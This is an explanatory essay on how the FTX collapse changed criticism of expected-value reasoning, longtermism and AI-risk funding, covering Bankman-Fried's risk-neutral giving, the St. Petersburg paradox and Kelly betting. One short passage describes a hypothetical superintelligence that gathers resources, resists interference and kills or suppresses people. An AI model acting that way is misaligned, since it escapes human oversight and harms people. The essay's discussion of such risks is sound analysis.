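# How the FTX collapse changed the criticism of expected-value reasoning in debates about AI risk

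## Expected value, longtermism and AI risk before FTX fell

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022, and in 2024 a US court sentenced its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison for fraud. Bankman-Fried belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. He had paid for research on the dangers of advanced AI and had argued publicly for taking enormous gambles whenever the expected value was positive. After the collapse, critics of the movement treated him as evidence against a style of reasoning in which people judge present actions by their benefits to vast numbers of people who may live in the future. That reasoning and most of the objections to it predate the scandal.

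The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can fund either a clinic that will certainly save 10 lives or a vaccine trial that has a 1 in 50 chance of saving 1,000 lives and will otherwise save nobody. The clinic's expected value is 10 lives and the trial's is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20. A risk-neutral donor, meaning one who ranks options by expected value alone, funds the trial despite the 98% chance that it will save nobody. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Christian Tarsney, describes expected value as the metric of orthodox decision theory. Using it for most ordinary choices is hard to object to, but problems arise when the probabilities are very small and the values very large, or when someone gambles with what belongs to other people.

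### Effective altruism and earning to give

Effective altruism began with a focus on global poverty. An AFP explainer published in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, in October 2026 traces the movement to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that anyone willing to ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices for strangers abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 two finance professionals, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, quit their jobs to launch GiveWell, which rates charities by how much good they do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income.

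Some effective altruists concluded that they could do more good by earning to give, which means taking a well-paid career in order to donate much of the income. Amia Srinivasan's *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a 2015 review of a book by MacAskill, sets out his calculation. A doctor in a very poor country might save the equivalent of 300 lives over a career, but if she turned the job down, somebody else would probably take it and save most of those people anyway. A financier who gave $50,000 a year for 40 years to a charity that distributes bednets against malaria could expect to save around 580 lives, at $3,400 each, and nobody else would have saved those people.

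MacAskill at first used the same reasoning to set aside the harm a lucrative job might do, since another banker would do the harm anyway. In an academic paper he compared the philanthropic banker to Oskar Schindler, who supplied munitions to the Nazis as a means of saving 1,200 Jews. By 2015 he and his colleagues at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, had conceded that a new banker may well add to the total number of bankers. They stopped endorsing the parts of banking that they thought did direct harm, and recommended quantitative trading, consulting and technology start-ups instead.

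Srinivasan instead argued that a person shouldn't deal in subprime mortgages even if the good effects outweigh the bad, because it is that person's own life and it matters what they do with it. Correcting the figures would not answer this objection. The objection also fits the FTX case more closely than much of what critics wrote in the following seven years, when they had mostly shifted their attention to the far future.

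### From malaria to extinction

Effective altruists had also turned to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Talk of these risks dominated much of a three-day conference they held at Google's headquarters in the summer of 2015, according to a Vox journalist whom Srinivasan cites. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the concept and supplied the arithmetic that made it compelling to people who already compared charities by expected value.

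Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, starts from a figure he regards as conservative. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, and a billion people at a time live on it for a century each, there is room for 10¹⁶ future lives. He leaves out space settlement and digital minds. Now suppose that some project cuts the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², a millionth of that is 10⁻⁸, and so:

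10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

The project is worth 100 million lives in expectation. It has a 1 in 100 million chance of making the difference between survival and extinction, so its expected value is large only because so many lives are at stake.

Bostrom also has a version of the argument that includes digital minds, and Srinivasan quotes it. He estimates 10⁵² possible lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, he values cutting existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives. His inputs multiply to 10³⁰ lives, not 10²⁰, so he understated his result by a factor of ten billion. The argument reads the same either way, which may be a reason to distrust one's grasp of such numbers. The philosopher David Thorstad has since argued, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, that such estimates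 inflate the value of reducing the risk.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) gave the fullest defence of its strong form in *The case for strong longtermism*. They hold that impact on the far future, meaning everything from about a century on, is the most important feature of our actions today. More exactly, they claim that in the most important decisions people now face, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and brings much larger benefits there than in the near future. They have in mind decisions about how a society or a philanthropist spends money that isn't tied to a cause, and which career a graduate picks.

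In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill compare spending on AI safety with spending on bednets. Bednets save a life for around $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives, which they take as roughly the best that money can do in the near term. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and they estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would avert 1 per cent of such catastrophes. The $1 billion would therefore cut the risk by 1 in 100,000, and $100 would cut it by 10⁻¹². The value of that reduction depends on how many people one expects to live in the future, so they calculate it for three different totals. They do the same for detecting the remaining large asteroids and for preparing against pandemics.

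| Lives saved in expectation per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the most cautious estimate of the future population, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, only AI safety still beats bednets, by a factor of 4,000. The AI safety estimate also has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists on what AI safety work achieves per dollar, so they rely on their own judgement, informed by expert surveys. They also tried much more pessimistic inputs: 10¹⁴ future people, a 0.001 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a billion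 dollars removing 0.001 per cent of that chance. The result is 0.001 lives per $100, which is worse than bednets, and Greaves and MacAskill dismiss this combination of inputs as unreasonable. Still, they list the cost-effectiveness numbers among the weakest points of their case, together with our ignorance of distant effects and the worry about fanaticism (preferring a tiny chance of an enormous good to a certain, moderate good).

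All of this is about which outcomes are better. To show what people ought to do, Greaves and MacAskill add the premise that one ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, and no serious side constraint rules it out. A side constraint is a moral rule, such as not stealing, that holds even when breaking it seems to produce more good. So the argument applies to where to donate and what job to take, but it doesn't justify stealing for the sake of the future. In a footnote, they ask whether it might justify atrocities, using the guillotine as an example. They answer that the rules against atrocities are close to absolute, and that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term good.

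The qualification was easy to leave out. In *Staking Our Future*, a paper from the same Oxford institute, Andreas Mogensen sums up the principle behind their argument more loosely, saying that when the stakes are high, constraints and personal prerogatives tend to be insignificant by comparison. A reader who knew only that version could reasonably conclude that moral rules become less binding as the stakes rise.

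### The case for AI safety without future people

Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways in which artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that far exceed humans in virtually every domain, could ruin the future. In one, a system pursuing its own aims gathers resources, resists interference, and kills or permanently suppresses people. In the other, an authoritarian state develops superintelligence first and uses AI police and AI armies to make its rule permanent.

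Either prospect is alarming even without counting 10¹⁶ future lives. Greaves and MacAskill report that experts tend to put the probability of existential catastrophe from superintelligence at 1 to 10 per cent, and that the median in a survey of 352 AI researchers was 5 per cent. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) put it at 1 in 10 over the coming century. If a good part of that risk falls within the lifetimes of people now alive, they face a risk of death or subjugation much larger than risks they already take steps to reduce. Cyclists, for example, wear helmets against a one-in-a-million chance of dying on a 35-mile ride. Research or regulation that can lower the danger is therefore worth having for the sake of people now alive alone.

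This argument is open to doubts about forecasting and engineering. Surveyed opinion about a technology that doesn't exist yet is weak evidence, and someone could accept the 5 per cent figure while doubting that any known research would reduce it. Philosophical objections to counting future people don't affect the argument. Before 2022, advocates often made it alongside the argument based on astronomical numbers of future people, and critics mostly answered the latter.

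### AI safety and AI ethics

By 2021 two groups of researchers were warning the public about AI, and they disagreed about what was urgent. In this dispute, AI safety means research and advocacy aimed at preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, and its researchers worry first about whether people could control a system much more capable than today's. AI ethics means research and advocacy centred on harms AI does now, such as discrimination, exploited labour and surveillance. Researchers in that field worry first about people whom a system already in use has wrongly turned down for a loan or flagged to the police. Some people care about both, but funders and legislators have to rank them.

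The best-known statement from AI ethics in these years was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major and the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. They asked whether language models had grown too big. Training such models uses a great deal of energy, and they pointed out that the communities likely to suffer most from climate change are among the least likely to benefit from the models. Text scraped from the internet over-represents dominant views and carries their prejudices into the model. Developers were assembling datasets too large to document. Because the output is fluent, readers assume that someone meant it. Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper.

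The paper listed dangers to people who were already alive. It recommended smaller models, curated data and consultation with the people affected, which were different remedies from the ones AI safety researchers were proposing. It didn't argue against longtermism, and extinction was not its subject.

### The present-harm objection before the collapse

The present-harm objection is that weighing vast future populations leads people to neglect or sacrifice those being harmed now. Srinivasan raised the concern about neglect in 2015. She wrote that, by Bostrom's calculations, trying to prevent a hypothetical catastrophe is better than helping people who actually exist, even if the attempt has an extremely remote chance of success. She added that the idea's popularity in Silicon Valley was unsurprising, since it implied that people in computing were doing work of overwhelming humanitarian importance.

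Émile Torres, a former longtermist who was then publishing as Phil Torres, made the objection far more aggressively in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in the magazine Current Affairs in July 2021, and in a later essay in Aeon. The main example in the first essay is climate change. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large donor to existential risk research, had said that climate change would not be an existential risk without a runaway scenario, and Ord had put its chance of causing existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, a hundredth of his figure for AI. Torres responded that rising seas and storms may displace 18 million people in Bangladesh by 2050. The same essay also cites a passage from the 2013 doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, who later ran FTX's longtermist grant programme, the Future Fund. Beckstead found it plausible that saving a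 life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more and their workers are more productive.

Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other very slightly raises the probability that 10¹⁴ future people come to exist. Torres argues that they would have to flip a coin, because on their view the two are equally good. This is a fair reading of their claim about value, since they equate saving a million lives with cutting extinction risk by one millionth of a percentage point if 10¹⁴ future people are at stake. Torres then goes further and says that Bostrom's larger numbers make it right to sacrifice billions of living people. That doesn't follow without another premise, because killing one group to benefit another is different from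 choosing which group to rescue, and Greaves and MacAskill's side constraints apply to such killing.

Torres knew that some longtermists had proposed such limits but didn't expect them to hold. If the end is a near-utopia with 10⁵⁸ inhabitants, Torres asked in the Aeon essay *Against longtermism*, "would any means be off-limits?" The Swedish scholar Olle Häggström had already voiced a similar fear about political leaders who took Bostrom's argument to heart. Torres also called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today" in the essay.

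Torres could support the claim about neglect with real people's statements and spending priorities, but the claim about sacrifice was only a prediction. The essays give no example of anyone harming others because of an expected-value calculation about the far future, and a defender could answer that nobody would.

Defenders of longtermism replied, sometimes conceding part of the criticism. In *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, a reply to an earlier short book by Torres, Haydn Belfield accepted many of the criticisms of Bostrom but denied that they applied to newer statements of the view, especially Ord's. Torres had also quoted Bostrom as making existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" while omitting the start of the sentence, which limits the claim to standard utilitarians. The dispute drew less attention outside these circles than one might expect.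 In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, another 2021 essay, the philosopher Alice Crary remarked that the movement had faced some grumbling and mockery from the left but had otherwise mostly escaped criticism.

The criticism that was hardest to dismiss came from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp at a sister centre in Cambridge when they published *Democratising Risk* in December 2021. They wanted more research on existential risk, but argued that the field had come to depend on what they called a techno-utopian approach, a mixture of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism that few people outside it share. They also objected that a small and unrepresentative group was using this approach to decide which dangers to humanity deserved attention. They asked for a wider range of views and for democratic checks on the power of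 those who study and fund the subject. Cremer later wrote that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, largely for fear of offending the funders.

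## Bankman-Fried's public case for risk-neutral giving, 2020–2022

The fear of offending funders that Cremer described soon centred on Bankman-Fried. In April 2022 a listener wrote to the 80,000 Hours podcast that Bankman-Fried's wealth was conceivably a third of everything donors had committed to effective altruism, and asked whether people would go out of their way not to antagonise him. Bankman-Fried replied that he wasn't going to "negatively fund" anybody, and that "You can't go below zero." He also said he was keen to pay people to tell him how he might be wrong.

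Bankman-Fried came to effective altruism as a physics student at MIT, when MacAskill met him for lunch and suggested earning to give. He worked at the trading firm Jane Street until 2017, then founded Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrencies, and in 2019 FTX. From late 2020 he explained in public why someone with his aims should take risks that would be crazy for an ordinary rich person. His reasoning holds up quite well for small donors but weakens as the donor gets richer, and by 2022 he was among the hundred richest Americans.

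### Why a donor should take the gamble

80,000 Hours summarised Bankman-Fried's position with two choices, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism*. In the first, you can have $1 million to keep or a 10% chance of $15 million. The gamble has the higher expected value, $1.5 million, but according to the summary it makes total sense to play it safe, because you would be devastated to lose and barely happier to win. In the second, you can donate $1 billion for certain or take a 10% chance of donating $15 billion, and the summary recommends the gamble.

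The difference comes from diminishing returns. A person's first million dollars buys a house and security, and the tenth buys much less. Economists often approximate this by assuming that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of wellbeing. Under that assumption, a 50% chance of losing half of one's wealth is only worth taking if the other 50% chance at least doubles it.

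In *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle*, Victor Haghani and James White (2022), who write for the investment firm Elm Wealth, estimate how cautious people are with their money. They imagine an investment with a 1% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake and a 99% chance of paying nothing. They think most affluent people would put in between 0.1% and 1% of their wealth, while someone who cared only about expected wealth would put in all of it. Even 20% is rash if the offer is repeated, because after twenty such bets the investor has an 82% chance of having lost 99% of their money.

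Bankman-Fried agreed that a selfish investor should be careful, but he gave Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, two reasons why a donor's position is different. The first was that good itself has no diminishing returns, since "more good is more good" and saving one life doesn't make the next one matter less. The second, which he was less sure of, was that money keeps buying good at about the same rate even when a donor gives billions. He pointed out that there are eight billion people, that governments spend tens of trillions of dollars a year, and that a single tropical disease can absorb $1 billion a year. He guessed that a donor could spend at least $100 billion before running out of good things to pay for. If so, a donor with $20 billion does about twice as much good as one with $10 billion, and should rank gambles by expected value alone.

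Bankman-Fried said much the same in *Sam Bankman-Fried*, a 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the Bahamas. He said that a person's marginal utility of money declines much more quickly than the world's, so people who want to help the world should take riskier careers than people who want to be comfortable. Patel also asked whether a philanthropist should worry if several projects are likely to succeed or fail together. "Expected value is expected value, right?" Bankman-Fried answered. He imagined two drugs, each with an even chance of saving one person's life, one in Bangladesh and one in Mexico. Neither patient cares whether the other's drug works, he argued, so it doesn't matter whether the outcomes are linked.

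That's correct for the two patients, because their gains simply add up. It is less convincing for a portfolio of charities. An event that wipes out every grant at once makes staff leave and closes projects that would have survived the loss of a single funder. Bankman-Fried knew that good outcomes can multiply instead of adding. He had blogged about it years earlier, and he told Wiblin that diversification is often better when the final result is a product of several factors.

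He applied the argument to careers as well. In a talk to Stanford's effective altruism group, he said that anyone earning to give who thought their plan had more than a 30% chance of hitting its target was "almost certainly not being ambitious enough". He said they should expect the median outcome to be a donation of zero or close to it. He described founding FTX in the same terms. Although he was the most optimistic person at Alameda, he gave the new exchange only a 20% chance of being at all successful. But the big exchanges were earning a few billion dollars a year, and a 20% chance of that was still worth around $400 million a year. He thought the gamble was good even after discounting that figure for the likelihood that a successful FTX wouldn't be the biggest exchange.

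Patel asked whether, in the long run, this would make utilitarian philanthropists the richest people in the world. Bankman-Fried thought they would be over-represented among "the most and maybe least successful". He openly acknowledged that most people who followed his advice would end up with little to give.

Bankman-Fried took the same attitude to his giving. He told Wiblin that his foundation was happy to give large sums with little evidence and little conviction, so long as a project looked great in expectation. He cited AI risk as a calculation that people had dismissed too quickly. Early advocates had argued that even a 1% chance of AI destroying the world this century would make the problem really important, and others had called that bullshit. Six years later, he said, it was basically the accepted view among effective altruists, and next time they might accept such an argument without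 the six-year delay.

But he didn't think the numbers were enough to decide what to fund. He said someone could doubt every approach tried so far for reducing AI risk and still think the problem would be the most important in the world if someone found a good one. He was also sceptical of anyone who put the probability of transformative AI ever arriving above 80%. He based his case for AI safety on the size of the stakes and admitted that he knew much less about what the money would achieve.

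### Cowen's game

The economist Tyler Cowen pressed Bankman-Fried on the argument in an episode of his podcast, Conversations with Tyler, recorded on 6 January 2022 and transcribed as *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, meaning that, like the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, he judged actions by the total happiness they produce. Cowen then asked whether a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare. "Yes, that I feel very strongly about," Bankman-Fried said.

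Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

Bankman-Fried answered, "With one caveat." He was assuming that the two Earths were in universes that don't interact. In the same universe, a second Earth might not double the value, because people from the first might eventually have colonised it anyway. Cowen told him to hold all that constant. Bankman-Fried asked how anyone would know that this was the game on offer, then said to put that aside and "take the pure hypothetical". Cowen asked what the chance was that anything would be left after repeated play: "Don't I just St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence?" Bankman-Fried replied, "Well, not necessarily. Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously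 valuable existence."

Bankman-Fried never plainly says yes in this transcript, although he does in Haghani and White's version of the exchange. Still, it is fair to read him as accepting the game, because both of his reservations were about whether Cowen's description was accurate, not about a 49% chance of losing everything. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, later testified that he made a similar remark about a coin flip, and the judge recalled it at sentencing.

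The St. Petersburg paradox that both men mention is an eighteenth-century puzzle about a lottery. A casino flips a fair coin until it lands tails. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. There is a half chance of $2, a quarter chance of $4 and an eighth chance of $8, so every possible length of game adds exactly $1 to the expected value:

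½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The sum never ends, so the ticket has an infinite expected value, and a risk-neutral gambler should pay any price for it. Almost nobody would. Half of all tickets pay $2, and only one in 512 pays $1,000 or more. Daniel Bernoulli's solution, published in 1738, was that gamblers care about something like the logarithm of their wealth. If so, the ticket is worth just $4 to someone who owns nothing else.

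In Cowen's game, too, the expected value comes to depend on outcomes that are extremely rare. But a lottery player can lose only the price of the ticket, whereas Cowen's player stakes everything that exists on each round. After n rounds there is a 0.51ⁿ chance that anything is left, and if anything is left there are 2ⁿ Earths. The expected number of Earths is therefore:

0.51ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1.02ⁿ

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths, if anything is left | Expected number of Earths |
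|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 700,000 | about 1 million | 1.49 |

Each round raises the expected value by 2% and cuts the chance of survival nearly in half. A risk-neutral player values ten rounds at 1.22 Earths, although there is a 99.88% chance that no Earth remains at the end.

Bankman-Fried's answer is right if the game has a fixed end. A player who commits to ten rounds might finish with 1,024 Earths. But Cowen had asked about continuing to play, and a player who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually, because the chance of survival falls towards zero as the rounds go on. Playing one more round always has a higher expected value than stopping, so a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop, even though never stopping is the worst policy available.

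Cowen then asked whether utilitarianism had any implications that Bankman-Fried couldn't accept. Bankman-Fried declined to name one, but said the framework got "really wacky and weird" with infinities. He said expected-value calculations work well when the numbers are finite, but nobody knows how to compare options once infinite happiness is possible. He thought this problem shouldn't be dismissed. He didn't connect it to the game he had just discussed, which has finite stakes in every round and goes wrong only because it never ends.

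### Kelly betting and the December 2020 thread

Gamblers had a well-known answer to the problem of ruin long before Cowen asked his question. In 1956 J. L. Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much of a bankroll to stake on a favourable bet that can be repeated many times. The online tutorial *The Kelly Criterion* introduces the idea with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. You have $100, you can bet on heads at even money, and you will play 300 times. If you bet $1 each time, you can expect to win $60.

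Kelly's rule, which is to stake 20% of whatever you currently have, does much better. If heads comes up 180 times, the expected number, the $100 grows to about $42,000. Staking everything every time has an even higher expected value, but it leaves you with nothing unless all 300 flips come up heads.

The rule follows from a short calculation. Let p be the chance of winning an even-money bet and f the fraction of the bankroll staked. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets, the average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, is:

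p × log(1 + f) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

The bankroll's long-run growth rate on an even-money bet is highest when the fraction staked is f = 2p − 1, where p is the probability of winning. That fraction is 20% for the 60% coin and 2% for a bet with the 51% odds in Cowen's game. At a 2% stake, the second bankroll grows slowly but reliably, by about 0.02% per bet. At a stake of about 4% it stops growing, and above that it shrinks over time even though each bet has a positive expected value; Cowen's game requires a stake of 100%.

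On 10 December 2020, Bankman-Fried posted a Twitter thread, which Haghani and White excerpt, on why he would bet more than the Kelly criterion recommends. His example was a person with $100,000 who is offered a bet that has a 10% chance of winning and pays 10,000 times the stake. Under the Kelly criterion, that person should bet $10,000. Bankman-Fried thought that reasonable in many cases but said he would bet about $50,000, because his utility function was "closer to linear" than logarithmic. He wrote that this meant a significant chance of failing to do much good, which he considered "ok."

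A person whose utility really was linear would bet the whole $100,000, so even in this thread he was more cautious than his theory implied. His approach still differs greatly from Kelly betting. If someone makes the bet ten times and wins once, which is the most likely result, staking 10% of the bankroll each time turns $100,000 into about $39 million, while staking half turns it into a little under $1 million. Betting half has the higher expected value only because of the rare runs in which the bettor wins several times.

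People who argue about the thread tend to disagree over whether Kelly's rule depends on how the gambler values money. Bankman-Fried treated it as advice for someone with logarithmic utility, which an altruist could ignore. Kelly wrote in his paper that the reason for the rule has nothing to do with how the gambler values money. Logarithms add up over repeated bets, and the law of large numbers then makes it nearly certain that the Kelly bettor eventually overtakes anyone who consistently stakes a different fraction. *On Kelly and altruism* likewise says that Kelly's rule isn't about optimising a utility function.

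Bankman-Fried's critics sometimes overstate their case by concluding that overbetting gives worse results even for someone with linear utility. Someone who cares only about the average across all possible outcomes does best by staking everything on favorable bets. Kelly's theorem doesn't contradict this, because it describes what happens in nearly all of those outcomes, not their average. A donor gets only one outcome, and whether that should make the donor more cautious is a question about values.

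### How straight is the line?

Bankman-Fried's better argument in the thread was empirical. The good that a dollar does depends on how much other people are already spending on the same problems, so a donor should add everyone else's money to their own before deciding how cautious to be. He wrote that against a backdrop of trillions of dollars, there is essentially no risk aversion on the scale of thousands or millions. If a donor's wealth W is much less than $1 trillion, maximising the expected value of log(W + $1 trillion) is almost the same as maximising the expected value of W.

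This is a good argument for most people who earn to give. If someone with $50,000 to donate loses it on a risky start-up, the total funding for malaria charities hardly changes. If the start-up turns it into $5 million, the charities can do about as much good with each dollar as they would have with the original $50,000.

The argument works less well for Bankman-Fried, because a trillion dollars was the wrong comparison. Most government spending has nothing to do with AI safety or the other unusual projects he wanted to fund. Wiblin cited an estimate by his colleague Benjamin Todd that donors had committed $46 billion to effective altruism, and the listener who wrote in thought that a third of such money might be Bankman-Fried's. Suppose his share was $15 billion and everyone else's was $31 billion, and that the good done rises with the logarithm of the total, as in his thread. If he were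 offered double or nothing on his $15 billion, he should accept only if his chance of winning was above 58%. With a trillion dollars of other people's money in the pool, the threshold would be 50.4%. A 51% bet would therefore be worth taking if he were a small contributor to a huge pool, but not if much of the pool were his.

A logarithm is only one guess at how quickly the returns diminish, but Bankman-Fried's own remarks suggest that they were diminishing. He told Wiblin that his biggest challenge in philanthropy would be finding people to carry out the projects he wanted to fund. He told Cowen that people who can start and lead a project were one of the scarcest things in effective altruism. He described AI as "more of a thinking thing than a money thing", except for buying computing power at some critical moment. Wiblin said that the pool of committed money had been growing by 35% a year,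 much faster than anyone had managed to spend it well. If good founders are scarce, the second $10 billion will do less than the first. Bankman-Fried replied that people weren't trying hard enough to find ways to spend a billion dollars, and he claimed to have six in mind.

Another weakness is that he counted losing everything as zero. *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism*, written just after the collapse, argues that effective altruists had developed the case for linear utility mostly for people managing their own savings. If they lose their money, they donate nothing, and the world is roughly where it would have been without them. But when an exchange that holds customers' deposits fails, it can leave those customers much worse off than if it had never existed, and it can harm charities that hired staff because they were promised grants. The post suggests that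 Bankman-Fried, perhaps without noticing, rounded such outcomes up to zero. That is a guess about his thinking, but it fits the gambles he described in public, which end either in a fortune to give away or in nothing to give.

The same post points out that founders usually become more careful as a company grows, partly because they now have a fortune to lose. Someone with linear utility would find a good bet as attractive at $5 billion as at $5 million. Bankman-Fried told Wiblin that in Alameda's early days a lot of things had been "balanced on a knife's edge", with a significant chance of going bust unless the firm handled them exactly right. He thought the firm's choices had probably been the right ones.

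He also seems to have believed that most of the danger had passed. When Wiblin asked for the odds that he would give away less than $1 billion, Bankman-Fried put them below 10%, saying that would be pretty difficult and "Something real bad would have to happen". He thought the chance of giving more than $50 billion was about even. FTX failed seven months later. His forecasts suggest that getting the probabilities wrong did at least as much damage as being neutral about risk, since a donor who ranks options by expected value relies entirely on the estimates.

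### Who agreed and who objected

Before Bankman-Fried, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had made a similar argument about how altruists should invest. Bankman-Fried extended it from investing to a whole career, and leading effective altruists encouraged him.

Wiblin stated the principle at least as boldly as his guest, Bankman-Fried. He said it would be madness for an individual to gamble $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing, but "from an altruistic point of view, it's not so crazy". The bet has no expected gain, so a risk-neutral donor would be indifferent to it. Wiblin immediately softened his claim, saying that altruists should be much more open to radical gambles of that kind, and Bankman-Fried completely agreed. The summary that 80,000 Hours published with the episode called Bankman-Fried's approach to philanthropy "totally rational but rarely seen". In November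 2022 the charity added a note saying it no longer endorsed him as a positive example.

Its article *Be more ambitious* also used him as a case study. It argued that underconfidence is a bigger danger than overconfidence for people who want to have an impact, provided that success is possible, the expected value is high and the downsides are limited. But its advice on limiting downsides was about readers protecting themselves by saving money, looking after their health and keeping a way back, as Bill Gates did by arranging to be able to return to Harvard if Microsoft failed. The Forum post complains that the article did not discuss protecting customers, employees or the charities that might come to depend on the money.

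MacAskill made the point about scale in an interview with the YouTuber Ali Abdaal, who had about three million subscribers. He said that another three million would hardly affect Abdaal's own happiness, but that if Abdaal wanted to do good, six million would probably be about twice as good as three million, at least as a first approximation. Although this example concerned audience size rather than leverage, it relied on the same assumption that the good done grows in proportion to scale.

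Bankman-Fried's success helped to persuade people. Wiblin recalled that when he first heard about Alameda, he wondered whether Bankman-Fried should become a grantmaker instead, since effective altruists already had billions they were struggling to spend. He said he now felt "like a bit of an idiot" for having thought so. But one fortune was weak evidence that Bankman-Fried's advice was good, especially since Bankman-Fried himself said that most people who followed it would fail. If many people take bets that usually fail, those invited onto podcasts will be the ones who won.

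The most prominent warning came from Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder, who by then was helping to run Open Philanthropy, the movement's other very large funder. In September 2022 he published the essay *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that maximising anything means being willing to give up everything else for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are really confident you have picked the right thing. In his view, effective altruists want to maximise the good, but they can't reliably define or measure it and disagree deeply about what it is.

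Karnofsky expected that a community whose members followed this aim without reservation would be bitterly divided, because people with different theories of the good would work towards opposite ends. He also expected it to contain many people nobody could trust, since it isn't obvious that a strict utilitarian will keep a promise when breaking it would serve the cause, or be honest when honesty makes a fundraising pitch less persuasive. He thought that most effective altruists behaved with integrity, but guessed that this was more in spite of utilitarianism than because of it. In his view, the members' moderation protected the movement, but nothing in its central ideas guaranteed that moderation, and growth could make the situation fragile. He asked effective altruists to keep deliberately tempering those ideas with pluralism and restraint.

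The essay raised a problem that Kelly's formula doesn't cover. A gambler who follows Kelly can still cheat, and someone who sincerely maximises has to decide afresh each time whether to keep a promise. The essay wasn't about FTX, and it didn't discuss bankruptcy or how much to stake on a bet. But of everything effective altruists wrote about maximisation before the collapse, it comes closest to describing what later went wrong.

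Within two weeks, David Manheim (2022) disputed Karnofsky's confidence that the movement mostly avoided the danger. In *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal*, he denied that effective altruism requires maximising. He also wrote that in many or most places the community had already gone too far towards maximising, and that this was causing substantial damage. Karnofsky partly agreed after FTX failed, saying that if he were writing the essay again, the section on how to avoid the pitfalls would be much less reassuring.

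## The fraud, the trial and the question of motive, 2022–2026

FTX's customers relied on its promise that their deposits remained theirs and that the exchange would not spend or invest them. Bankman-Fried repeated the promise in public while moving billions of dollars in deposits to Alameda, the trading firm he also controlled. A Manhattan jury convicted him in November 2023 on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in June 2026. Judge Barrington Parker (2026) wrote for that court in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* that Bankman-Fried "does not meaningfully contest" the substantial evidence against him. His motive is far less settled, and much of the later criticism of expected-value reasoning depends on it.

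### How the deposits reached Alameda

Alameda was FTX's largest customer and its main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other customers could trade quickly. In return, FTX gave it a line of credit. Favourable terms for a market maker needn't harm anyone, but Alameda used its credit to draw other customers' money for purposes unrelated to market making.

Some of the money reached Alameda directly from customers. In its early days FTX had no bank account for customers' dollars, so customers wired them to accounts that Alameda controlled. If someone sent $10,000, FTX's website showed a balance of $10,000, but the cash was in Alameda's account, where Alameda could spend it. Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX and ran its technology, told the jury that some of the money customers thought they had deposited with FTX "went into Alameda's bank account instead."

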